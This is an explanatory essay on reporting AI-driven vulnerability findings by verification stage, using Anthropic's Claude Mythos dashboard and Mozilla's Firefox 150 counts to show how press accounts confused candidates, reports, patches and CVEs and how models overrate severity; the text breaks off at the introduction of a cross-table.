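# How AI labs should report findings at each stage of verification

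## What a verification funnel is and how its figures get confused

A verification funnel is the sequence of checks that an AI model's findings pass through, with fewer findings left at each stage. The model produces findings, people check some of them, outsiders accept some of those, and a small remainder leads to practical changes. Software security is a well-documented example. AI companies use language models to search large amounts of code for flaws that attackers could exploit, and they announce the results as counts of flaws suspected, checked, reported and fixed. The largest count can be sixty times the smallest, yet news outlets, security analysts and occasionally the companies themselves have quoted one count when they meant another.

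Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard for its scan of open-source software, with a count for almost every stage. It began the scan in February 2026 with an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model. In April it also launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to the same model so that they could search their own systems. Press coverage has tended to conflate the scan with the partners' work.

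### From suspicion to fix

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in unintended ways. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, for instance to read private data or take over a machine. The same kind of crash may be harmless in one program and serious in another, depending on whether an outsider can trigger it.

The funnel starts when the model suspects a flaw in a project's code. The suspected flaw is called a candidate, which the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced" before any triage. The model also rates the candidate's severity, or how much damage the flaw could do, as low, medium, high or critical, but nobody else has yet checked its judgments.

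Triage is the next stage, in which reviewers decide whether each flaw is real, how severe it is, and which flaws should be dealt with first. Anthropic hires six outside security firms for this. A firm tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real, and reassesses its severity. If it is real, the firm writes a report for the maintainer, the person responsible for that piece of software. A true positive is a candidate that turns out to be real, and a false positive is a false alarm. In practice, both labels record a reviewer's judgment, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of these judgments may be wrong.

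In direct disclosure, Anthropic bypasses the firms and sends a finding to the maintainer without independent human review. In the dashboard's first version, put online in May, Anthropic (2026) said it did this when maintainers asked. In the November version, it describes such requests as only one of the cases where it does this.

The maintainer then decides whether to accept the report, and may give the flaw another severity rating. Acceptance normally leads to a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, though users still have to install it. The last stage is a public advisory, which may be a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities), a notice on the code-hosting site GitHub, or both. Maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing an advisory.

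Details of a reported flaw stay private for a fixed period so that attackers do not learn of it before users have a fix. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for others. The change does not cover findings that no human has reviewed.

One flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, passed through every stage of the funnel. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found the flaw and built a working attack that would let someone forge website certificates, so that a fake bank site would look genuine. The maintainers fixed it, and it entered the catalogue as CVE-2026-5194. It added one each to the counts of candidates, reports and patches, and at least one to the count of identifiers.

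### The counts of 2 November 2026

The table gives Anthropic's figures for findings of every severity, with the event that puts a finding in each row.

| Stage | Count | What puts a finding in this row |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | A Claude model suspected a flaw |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | A firm examined the candidate, whatever it concluded |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | The firm judged the flaw real |
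| Reported after review | 1,862 | The maintainer received a report on a finding that had gone through a firm |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | The maintainer received a report without that independent check |
| Reported in all | 5,087 | Either kind of report (the sum of the two rows above) |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer responded to the report |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer released a fix after the report |
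| Identifiers assigned | 733 | An authority issued a CVE (230) or a GitHub advisory (503) |

The firms have reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17 percent of the total, and confirmed 6,009 of them. Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent is 6,009 divided by 6,376, so it applies only to the reviewed candidates. Far fewer findings have gone to maintainers than the firms have confirmed. Anthropic attributes this gap to limited capacity, but the 6,009 also include real bugs that somebody had already reported and others that the maintainer will probably never fix.

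The funnel stops narrowing at the reporting stage because direct disclosures are added there. They make up 63 percent of all the reports maintainers have received, and the dashboard labels them "may contain false positives". Yet the top of the same page states that Anthropic has "disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities", when 5,087 is the number of reports by the dashboard's own definitions.

Acknowledgement is easy to mistake for acceptance. The glossary asks only that the maintainer has responded, so on its wording a reply that rejects the report counts as well. The dashboard has no row for acceptance. Nor are the 629 patched findings a subset of the 3,635 acknowledged ones, since some maintainers fix a flaw without ever answering. And there are more identifiers than patches because the last row covers every finding in the ledger, fixed or not, and one finding can carry several. (The ledger is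 Anthropic's public list of findings. It shows each as a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that commits Anthropic to the content without revealing it, until the details can come out.)

Some rows have also changed meaning over time. In May, the last row was "security advisories published" and its figure was 88, which Anthropic described as a subset of the 97 findings patched by then. That figure is not directly comparable with November's 733, which counts identifiers for flaws in any state. May's candidates also came only from Mythos Preview, while November's total includes candidates from other Claude models.

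### How the May counts went astray

On 22 May 2026 the dashboard showed 23,019 candidates. Firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports, 467 after review and 1,129 directly, and had acknowledged 1,451. Anthropic published its *Project Glasswing* update the same day, with further figures for the high and critical findings alone. Within days, several accounts had combined numbers that should be kept separate.

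One mix-up concerns the number of projects the model scanned. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on the news site Help Net Security that draws on figures from a software company called Echo, says Anthropic "pointed Claude Mythos Preview at 281 open-source projects" and collected 23,019 candidates. According to Anthropic's update, the scan covered more than 1,000 projects. The 281 figure is from a different stage and counts the projects whose maintainers had received at least one report. The error raises the average number of candidates per project from at most 23 to 82. An earlier Help Net Security story, *Anthropic*, gave the correct, larger number of projects.

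Pogorelec adds that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119 candidates. No hired firm had, but maintainers already had 1,129 unvetted reports. They had acknowledged at least 984 of these, a minimum that assumes they also replied to all 467 reviewed reports. An acknowledgement is weaker than a review, and the counts don't show how closely the maintainers looked, but people outside Anthropic had seen some of the candidates that no firm had reviewed.

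A more widespread error was to count the open-source scan's findings as part of the partners' findings. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Project Glasswing had uncovered more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities, and that "of these vulnerabilities" 6,202 affected open-source projects. Anthropic's update attributes the 10,000 to the partners "collectively" and describes the scan's findings as "in addition to" theirs. The 6,202 is the model's estimate of how many high or critical flaws the scan found. Anthropic is partly to blame for the confusion, because the second sentence of its update credits the same 10,000 to "we and our approximately 50 partners", and a reader who stopped there could fairly conclude that the scan was included. Adding the two figures would not give a reliable total either, because Anthropic does not say how many of the partners' findings had been confirmed.

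Daily Security Review's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* went further by attributing all ten thousand findings to the open-source scan and counting them as CVE catalogue entries, when the scan had produced 88 published advisories. Nearly six months later, the security company VulnCheck could trace only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, according to its own count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

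The same Hacker News story makes a less obvious but more damaging error by presenting the 1,726 confirmed findings as the outcome of checking the 6,202. A reader who divides one by the other gets 28 percent, and may conclude that nearly three quarters of the model's serious findings were false alarms or had failed review. But the 1,726 cover all severities, and most of the 6,202 had not yet been reviewed. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the high and critical findings and judged 1,587 of those, or 90.6 percent, to be real. They agreed with the high or critical rating in 1,094 cases. Three days after Anthropic's announcement, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, repeated the error in a bulletin, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026), with The Hacker News as its source.

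SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* also misreported the model's rating count as a forecast. It said the company believed the number of severe vulnerabilities "may reach 6,200" as scanning went on. But 6,202 was the number of findings the model had already rated high or critical, and Anthropic's actual projection was lower, at nearly 3,900. Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* (2026) repeated SecurityWeek's sentence word for word.

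Patch rates can be misread in a similar way. A caption in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* says that of 23,019 vulnerabilities found, "only 97 have actually been patched". Those 97 are 0.4 percent of all the findings, but 6 percent of the 1,596 that maintainers had been told about. Both shares are low, but the smaller one mostly reflects findings that nobody had yet reported to maintainers.

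In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message sent to a security mailing list the day after the dashboard appeared, Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith (2026) explained that "disclosed" on that page means reported to maintainers, not made public. Bruce Schneier (2026), a veteran writer on security, found that almost nothing had been patched and wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand". Comparing the patches with the reports instead of the candidates resolves some of that puzzle. Relabelling the figures can't answer his other complaint, that Anthropic was asking for trust while holding back the details.

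The confusion continued after the May figures. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that staff had managed to review about 6,000 candidates, then called them "6,000 vulnerabilities" in the next sentence. This presents the number of candidates examined as the number of vulnerabilities found, although the numerical error is small because the confirmation rate was above 90 percent.

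A month later, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 4,866 of 5,276 ledger entries, or "almost 13%", had gone to maintainers. The correct share is 92 percent; 4,866 is about 13 percent of all 37,966 candidates. The article also describes the 5,276 entries as validated, but they are the entries left after duplicates and withdrawals were removed, and the ledger includes direct disclosures that no firm had checked.

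Some of these mistakes make the model look more productive than the evidence supports (ten thousand CVEs, 82 candidates per project), and others make it look worse (a 28 percent confirmation rate, a 0.4 percent patch rate). Bias for or against Anthropic would therefore explain only some of them. More often, someone copied a number from one page to another without its denominator or the name of whoever had done the judging. The glossary on Anthropic's site defines most of the terms correctly, but that didn't help people reading ThaiCERT's bulletin. What must accompany a figure wherever it is quoted so that nobody mistakes it for the next stage's figure?

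## What counts as one finding

A lab that reports a number of findings should first say what it is counting. A lab that announces a thousand findings may be counting crashes, suspected flaws, coding mistakes, bug tracker entries or CVEs, and the same flaws give a different total depending on the unit.

Anthropic (2026) counts each "distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" as a candidate. A crash means that the model ran a program on some input and the program failed, while a hypothesis may be only a passage of code that the model flagged as suspect. The November total of 37,966 candidates combines the two. The definition also gives no test for whether two crashes are distinct.

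Counting crashes can inflate the number of findings. Suppose a program frees a block of memory but keeps using a pointer to it, a mistake known as a use-after-free. The program may crash at any of the places where it uses that pointer, so a tool that sorts crashes by the line where the program stopped will count one mistake several times. The root cause is the mistake itself, which a programmer could remove with a single fix.

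Sorting by line can also hide bugs. One finding on Anthropic's dashboard, a flaw in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, is titled "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That file comes from AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it accesses memory illegally, and not from FreeRDP itself, so different programs with unrelated bugs could all crash at line 827.

CVEs do not match findings one to one either. The FreeRDP finding has two CVEs, and a finding in the operating system FreeBSD also has two. Anthropic counts the FreeBSD finding as one, but it apparently has two root causes, since its title joins two separate memory errors with a plus sign. A finding in the network analyser Wireshark has one CVE and one GitHub advisory, so it accounts for two of the dashboard's 733 identifiers.

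Other flaws never get a CVE, since Anthropic leaves that choice to maintainers. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities and described three of them. *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Malcolm, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reports that none of the three appeared to have a CVE. For two of them, Malcolm could find no release with the fix. He could not tell whether the maintainers considered the flaws unimportant, and he wondered whether the other 500 or so lacked CVEs as well.

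### Firefox 150

On 21 April 2026 Mozilla released version 150 of its Firefox browser and announced that the release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The same day Mozilla (2026) published the release's security advisory. It listed 41 CVEs at first and now lists 43, only three of which credit Claude.

In flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026), the security researcher Davi Ottenheimer argued that the advisory did not support Mozilla's April announcement. In February, Mozilla had announced 22 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped to find, and the advisory for that release credited Anthropic with 22 CVEs. In April, the announced number was ninety times the credited number. Ottenheimer suspected that Mozilla had changed what it counted without telling anyone. He considered whether the missing bugs might be in the advisory's three "roll-up"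 entries, each of which groups many memory bugs under a single CVE, but rejected the idea because those entries named Mozilla's engineers and not Anthropic.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* instead concluded from the same gap that many of the 271 were probably minor or fell short of the threshold for a CVE.

Both inferences were wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026) explained that the three roll-ups held 154, 55 and 107 bugs, for a total of 316. Mozilla's staff had run the model themselves, so Mozilla treated the bugs as internal discoveries and credited them to its own engineers. If all 271 are in the roll-ups, as the explanation implies, Mozilla found the other 45 through manual inspection, other models, and fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs until it crashes).

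The three CVEs that credit Claude were not among the 271. Anthropic's researchers had sent those bugs to Mozilla a couple of months earlier, so critics who divided one number by the other were comparing two separate sets of bugs.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug, not that anyone has built a working attack. Mozilla usually rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause. A single bug is rarely enough to take over Firefox, which runs web content inside a restricted process called a sandbox.

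| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 423 | Security bugs that Mozilla fixed in all its April releases |
| 316 | Bugs inside the three roll-up CVEs of Firefox 150 |
| 271 | Bugs that Mythos Preview found and Firefox 150 fixed |
| 180 | Bugs among the 271 that Mozilla rated high |
| 41 | CVEs in the Firefox 150 advisory at first |
| 3 | CVEs in that advisory that credit Claude, none of them among the 271 |

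The 423 bugs include the 271, another 111 that Mozilla found internally, and 41 that outsiders reported. (The advisory also lists 41 CVEs, but this is a coincidence.) Mythos Preview also found roughly a third of the 111, but those were fixed in other releases, so the model's total for the month was a little over 300.

Part of Ottenheimer's complaint still stands. The roll-up entries do not show how many bugs they hold, so nobody could have reconciled the announcement with the advisory on the day. He was also right that something had changed since February. The change was in where the bugs came from, since Mozilla's announcements counted bugs both times. In February the bugs came from outside Mozilla, which gives each outside report its own CVE, so the number of bugs matched the number of CVEs. In April they came from inside Mozilla, and the two numbers no longer matched.

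When a reader posted a Mozilla developer's explanation of this under the article, Ottenheimer replied that the episode looked like "attribution fraud". That charge is hard to support, because Mozilla ordinarily groups its staff's discoveries this way, whatever tool they used. He had also inferred from the credits that Claude was not finding sandbox escapes, the flaws that let an attacker out of the restricted process. But Mozilla opened a dozen reports from its AI-assisted work in May, and several describe sandbox escapes.

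Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) also changed the unit in its headline. The post quoted Mozilla's announcement accurately, but the announcement said "vulnerabilities". Security people usually keep "zero-day" for a flaw that somebody could exploit before the software's makers know about it, and one commenter objected that most of the 271 did not qualify. Mozilla had invited the slip by titling its own post "The zero-days are numbered", a title reported in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

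### Fedora's release decision

The missing detail had a practical consequence within a day. Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, was close to releasing version 44, and the current release candidate contained Firefox 149. On 22 April, Williamson (2026) asked in a Red Hat bug tracker entry, *Firefox 150 fixes 271 unspecified security issues (F44 blocker consideration)*, whether the project should rebuild the release with Firefox 150.

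Fedora's rule forbids a release with any known security bug rated "important" or higher on Red Hat's scale if a later package update cannot satisfactorily resolve it. The standard example is a flaw that affects people during installation. To apply the rule, Fedora needed the severity of at least one bug, but Mozilla had announced only a total. Another contributor pointed to the advisory, where no entry was rated above "high". Williamson looked more closely and decided that this could not be the list of Mythos bugs, because it was too short and the credits didn't match. He had run into the same roll-ups as Ottenheimer.

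At the release meeting on 23 April, Fedora accepted the issue as a blocker, a problem that it must fix before shipping. Without definite information, those at the meeting thought it much safer to assume that some of the 271 were important than that none were. The decision required little extra work because a newer release candidate already contained Firefox 150. Mozilla's severity breakdown, about two weeks later, suggests that Fedora guessed correctly, as far as the two rating scales can be compared (Williamson called the mapping between them "sometimes strangely unpredictable"). A project facing a more laborious rebuild would have needed the breakdown in April.

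A count of tracker entries can also be a poor measure of the number of bugs, as Red Hat's tracker shows. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and Thunderbird 150* (2026) is a single entry covering the 154 bugs in the largest roll-up, and Williamson's single entry covers all 271.

### Duplicates, withdrawals and lowered totals

A model that searches the same code repeatedly will report some flaws more than once. Labs merge these duplicate reports, a step called deduplication, at different points. Mozilla's system compares new reports with known issues as part of its normal bug handling. In an earlier search by Anthropic's security researchers, Claude deduplicated its own output before any human saw it, VentureBeat reported. A lab that merges reports late will publish higher totals in the meantime and may later have to lower them.

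Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a September post for VulnCheck, found two duplicates among the 2,736 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. By 2 November, the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates among 7,349 entries, or more than a fifth. (VulnCheck's November post gives 1,670 in a table and 1,654 in the text, but only 1,654 makes the ledger's categories add up to 7,349.) EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) points out that the earlier ledger labelled its two entries "merged", so the categories are not strictly comparable. The change of label does not explain the rise to 1,654, but Anthropic may have started looking for duplicates more carefully.

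Anthropic marks a ledger entry as a duplicate when it discovers that the entry is the same bug as "another of our findings". The 1,654 duplicates are therefore entries for bugs that Anthropic had already counted, which is a fault in its totals. Garrity took the rise in duplicates as proof of his September warning that the longer Anthropic holds on to findings, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the bugs first. Under Anthropic's definition, the duplicates are not evidence of that.

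Other evidence supports Garrity's worry. In September he found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and in November Anthropic wrote that it was seeing more rediscovery of the same bugs, though it gave no rate. Anthropic records such cases separately, either by withdrawing the entry or by giving the finding a "duplicate" verdict on its own page. "Duplicate" therefore has two meanings on the same website, so Garrity's mistake is understandable.

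"Withdrawn" is a mixed category too. It grew from 245 entries to 419 over the same period, and it includes findings that Anthropic retracted, findings that repeated a known issue, and entries that Anthropic replaced because somebody had edited the details, which changes the entry's hash. A replaced finding still stands under its new entry, so 419 is not a count of false alarms.

On 2 November Anthropic published lower totals than it had a month before for reports to maintainers, acknowledgements, and direct reports. Anthropic explained in a note that many of the reported findings had turned out to duplicate its other findings, and that it had stopped counting the duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The note does not give the size of the reductions.

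Poireault reports that Anthropic said on 8 October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. The November dashboard shows 3,225. The difference of about 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same reports. If the difference does consist of duplicates, most of the duplicates in the ledger were sent to maintainers without independent human review. The lower total is a better count of bugs, but the higher one better reflects how many reports Anthropic had asked maintainers to read.

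Anthropic lowered other totals but not the number of candidates, 37,966. Because it counts candidates before any triage, that number probably still includes the repeats, and nobody knows how many separate bugs it represents. Some of the 5,276 ledger entries that remain after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals may also be repeats that nobody has matched yet. Outsiders could follow the change only because Anthropic, to its credit, leaves duplicate and withdrawn entries visible in the ledger.

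### Code, runs, cost, model and dates

Even from a count of separate bugs, readers can learn little about a model unless they know how much effort went into the search. The most obvious measure of that effort is the amount of code covered. The Next Web reports that the February search of Firefox with Opus 4.6 covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 unique reports, 22 of them security bugs, or about one security bug for every 270 files. Readers can't calculate the same rate for April's 271 bugs because Mozilla's account doesn't give the number of files.

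The twelvefold rise in Firefox findings, from 22 to 271, does not measure how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6. Mozilla had switched to a stronger model, but it had also built its own search system since February. It credits both the models and its improved methods for the rise, without saying how much each contributed.

Anthropic gives the size of its open-source scan as a number of projects, which is a poor measure of how much code the scan covered. The Linux kernel and jq, a small command-line tool, each count as one project.

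The number of runs matters because a language model's answers vary, so a second pass over unchanged code can turn up new candidates as well as old ones. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans enrolled projects. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he didn't think Anthropic officially states which model the service uses or how often it rescans. Without that information, a maintainer who hears nothing for two months can't tell whether the code is clean or Anthropic hasn't scanned it again.

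Reporting the cost would let readers compare a model with the alternatives, such as more fuzzing or a team of human auditors. Mozilla does not give the price of its search, but it does say that more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, so the expense includes their labour as well as the cost of running the model.

Dates and model versions matter most when a total grows. Anthropic had 26,153 candidates in late August and reported over 29,000 by 8 October. On 2 November, the dashboard showed 37,966. The total therefore grew by about 3,000 in six weeks, then by almost 9,000 in less than four. The faster growth could come from a newer model, more code, repeated scans, the launch of OSS Scanner or a change in what Anthropic counts as distinct. The November total comes without a breakdown by model, the amount of code scanned or the number of runs, so an outsider cannot tell whether Claude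 became better at finding bugs in October or Anthropic just searched more.

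## Severity rated by the model

Labs usually report a separate total for serious findings, meaning those rated high or critical, and headlines tend to cite that total. For most of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates, the only severity rating so far comes from the model that found them.

### Scores and levels

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a widely used scale that rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3, as Feng, Li and Zhang explain in *Narratives Mislead* (2026), an assessor answers eight questions. Four concern how difficult an attack is: whether the attacker can work over a network or needs closer access, whether the attack depends on special conditions, what privileges the attacker must already hold, and whether a victim must first do something, such as open a file. The fifth, called scope, is whether the damage can spread to resources that a different security authority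 controls. The last three are about how badly the attack would harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or services.

A fixed formula turns the answers into a score, so the only judgment is in choosing the answers. Scores up to 3.9 are low, those from 4.0 are medium, those from 7.0 are high and those from 9.0 are critical. In one case that Feng and colleagues worked through, changing a single answer moved the score by up to 1.4 points, which can be enough to change the level. According to Sophos's list of inputs, CVSS version 4.0 adds a question about attack requirements and has separate questions about harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems.

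These questions produce a base score, which describes the flaw itself. CVSS has further questions about current attacks and a particular organisation's circumstances, but the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides only base scores. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Experienced assessors can also disagree about the base score. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2023-29578, which NVD scored at 8.8 (high) and the security company Snyk at 5.5 (medium). Second scores may become rarer, because NIST, the agency that runs NVD, will no longer routinely add its own score to certain CVEs (NIST, 2026).

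Other projects skip the formula and choose a level directly. At curl, the security team rates a flaw low if it is very hard or unlikely to trigger, for instance because it needs rarely used options. A medium flaw is easier to trigger but usually needs something else to go wrong before it becomes serious. A high flaw is serious in itself and not hard to exploit. A critical flaw lets a remote attacker take over a system without logging in or any action by the user, in a common configuration on a popular platform. The team considers most of the factors in CVSS and some that CVSS leaves out, such as how people build the software and which protocols they use.

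Daniel Stenberg's blog post *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) explains why curl rejects CVSS. He thinks the system might work for an assessor who knows exactly how people use a product, but curl runs in more than twenty billion installations. The formula also has no input for a flaw that affects only a few users or an unusual platform. His main example is CVE-2024-11053, which curl's team had rated low. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds scores to CVE entries that lack them, rated it 9.1, or critical. Stenberg proposed 5.3, a score he could get the calculator to produce, and within ninety minutes CISA changed its score to 3.4 without explanation.

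A score of 3.4 is in the low range, so the final CVSS rating matched the curl team's. The episode is therefore better evidence against hurried scoring by outsiders than against the formula. A model that rates a flaw from the source code alone is in a similar position to those outsiders.

### What the model cannot read in the code

A model can often tell from a function's code that the function writes past the end of a block of memory. The severity of that bug depends on facts that are mostly outside the function's code. One is reachability, meaning whether an attacker's data can ever get to the function. In a library, this may depend on which programs call it. Another is deployment, such as whether users have the affected feature switched on. A third is the project's threat model, meaning the attackers and kinds of harm that the project commits to defending against.

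The severity of a crash depends on the threat model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a flaw that lets an attacker crash any machine that runs the operating system OpenBSD and responds over TCP, the internet's basic transport protocol. The flaw makes OpenBSD write through a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, and the team considered it the most critical flaw that the model found in OpenBSD. But if a malicious server can crash curl with a null pointer, curl's maintainers will probably not count that as a security problem, because such a server could already cause trouble by stalling and they expect applications to cope with ordinary crashes.

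Anthropic could easily supply some of this context by including curl's published policy in the model's instructions. Garrity suspects that Claude rates severity with a generic prompt, when one written by a specialist might do much better. Information about deployment is harder to provide, since even the maintainers don't know how all those copies of curl are set up.

An assessor who lacks these facts has to make assumptions. NVD assumes the worst, and its stated practice is to give 10.0 to a vulnerability published without any details. Language models also tend to rate severity too high. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 reports from the bug bounty site Huntr for which the vendor and the person who reported the flaw had agreed on a CVSS rating. With the best prompting result, a model chose the correct severity level for 49.6 percent of reports, compared with 39.2 percent for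 always answering "medium". Under every prompting method, the models rated at least 45 percent of reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

When a report called a harm possible, the models often treated it as demonstrated, and they filled gaps with the worst plausible case. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible attack can justify a high score, while a low score requires confidence that no worse attack exists. A bug report or a passage of code usually doesn't provide that confidence.

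Most of these models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are much weaker than the ones Anthropic uses for its scan. They also read reports written by people who are generally paid more for severe flaws, whereas Claude reads the code. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of over 31,000 CVE entries, recommended giving models richer context. But the extra text in the Huntr reports included speculation that misled the models.

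In a smaller test, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, made the same kind of mistake. It read a report about a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. It inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw at 6.1. NVD had given the flaw 3.5 and Huntr 8.1, so whether 6.1 was too high depends on which score is used for comparison. When Feng and colleagues allowed the model to mark an answer as undetermined, it did so for every report about a library, where the attacker's position depended on the calling program. A lab could offer its model the same option.

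Claude does not rate every flaw as severe. It rated 44 of the 45 flaws that OSS Scanner reported to curl in November 2026 as low severity and one as medium, though Stenberg writes that the curl team judged most of them to be ordinary bugs.

### The 198 reports of April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of high and critical vulnerabilities. Hardly anyone outside the company could check this, so Carlini and colleagues compared the model's severity ratings with those of expert contractors, who had reviewed 198 of its reports by hand. The contractors gave the same rating in 89 percent of cases and came within one level of it in 98 percent. The team wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones, but acknowledged that they could not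 be certain.

Anthropic does not say in the post how it chose the 198. It does describe its usual process, in which a second copy of the model filters out bugs that are real but minor, and staff then send the "highest severity bugs" to human reviewers. The 198 therefore probably came from the top of the model's list. Such a sample is relevant to other findings with top ratings, which were the ones Anthropic was making claims about, but it could hardly reveal serious flaws that the model had rated low. Anthropic also does not say whether the contractors saw Claude's ratings before giving their own. Seeing them first could have moved the contractors' ratings closer to Claude's.

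Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on "just 198 manual reviews". The model itself rated those flaws as severe, and the reviews were evidence that its ratings could be trusted. 198 reviews is a reasonable number for this, since a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of four to five points around 89 percent. However, it is unclear how the 198 were selected, which is a bigger weakness than the sample's size.

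Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called the result "impressive, but incomplete" because Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged harmless code. Their main objection was sound when they made it, because agreement between two assessors on a flaw's severity doesn't show how many other reports described no flaw. In May, Anthropic published a confirmation rate for reviewed findings. Schneier and Lie also wrote that contractors had agreed with the model 198 times, but 198 was the total number of reviews.

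### Claude's ratings and the maintainers'

In September 2026 Garrity looked at the ledger findings that both Claude and the software's maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given only 51.3 percent those ratings. He concluded that Claude appeared to overestimate severity.

The two shares differ by 40 points, so Claude and the maintainers must have disagreed on at least 40 percent of the findings. Exact agreement was therefore at most 60 percent, compared with 89 percent in April. That gap is too large to result from using a different statistic. Both results can still be correct, because they compare Claude with different people on different findings.

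The April assessors were contractors hired by Anthropic, while the September assessors were responsible for the software. According to Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers often apply severity rules that are not available to Claude when it runs, so a flaw that one project rates critical may be rated low by another. A maintainer's rating is therefore better informed, but it may not be neutral, because a high rating creates urgent work. At curl, for example, it can be a reason to bring forward a release.

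The samples also differ. Anthropic defines a maintainer's rating as one the maintainer has provided, typically in a published advisory, so most of the findings in Garrity's comparison were probably among the 202 that the ledger then listed as fixed. Nobody knows how large the gap would be for the thousands of findings that maintainers had not rated.

Anthropic prioritises severe candidates, which probably makes the gap look wider than it would be across all candidates. In May, Claude had rated 27 percent of its candidates high or critical, but it gave those ratings to 91.5 percent of the findings in Garrity's comparison. When nearly every finding starts in the top two levels, almost any correction that moves one into or out of those levels has to be downward. A fair measure of overrating would include many more findings that Claude had rated medium or low.

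Garrity had raised another problem in June, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026). The ledger shows severity levels without the CVSS answers behind them, so an outsider can't tell why two assessors disagreed or whether they used the same scale. Publishing both sets of answers would reveal, for example, a case where Claude assumed an attacker could reach a function over the network but the maintainer knew that only a local user could.

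The severity rating also affects how and when a flaw is disclosed. The curl project asks people to report low and medium flaws in public but keeps high and critical ones private until it ships a fix, so an underrated flaw could become public while users are still exposed. The rating determines which of Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines applies. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that Anthropic will generally defer to the maintainer if they disagree about the rating, except in cases such as when there is credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

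### The direction of disagreement

An overall agreement rate leaves out whether the model's errors run high or low. Suppose reviewers rate 60 of 100 flaws as serious and 40 as minor, and two invented models rate the same flaws:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reviewers both rate it serious | 60 | 50 |
| Only the model rates it serious | 10 | 0 |
| Only the reviewers rate it serious | 0 | 10 |
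| Model and reviewers both rate it minor | 30 | 40 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Serious flaws by the model's count | 70 | 50 |

A lab using Model A and a lab using Model B could both truthfully report 90 percent agreement, but the first would announce ten too many serious flaws and the second ten too few. The ten flaws the second lab left out would wait at the bottom of its review queue.

A full cross-table avoids this problem by giving the number of findings for every pair of ratings. Anthropic's dashboard now includes one, which compares Claude's first rating with the outside firm's for 1,868 findings:

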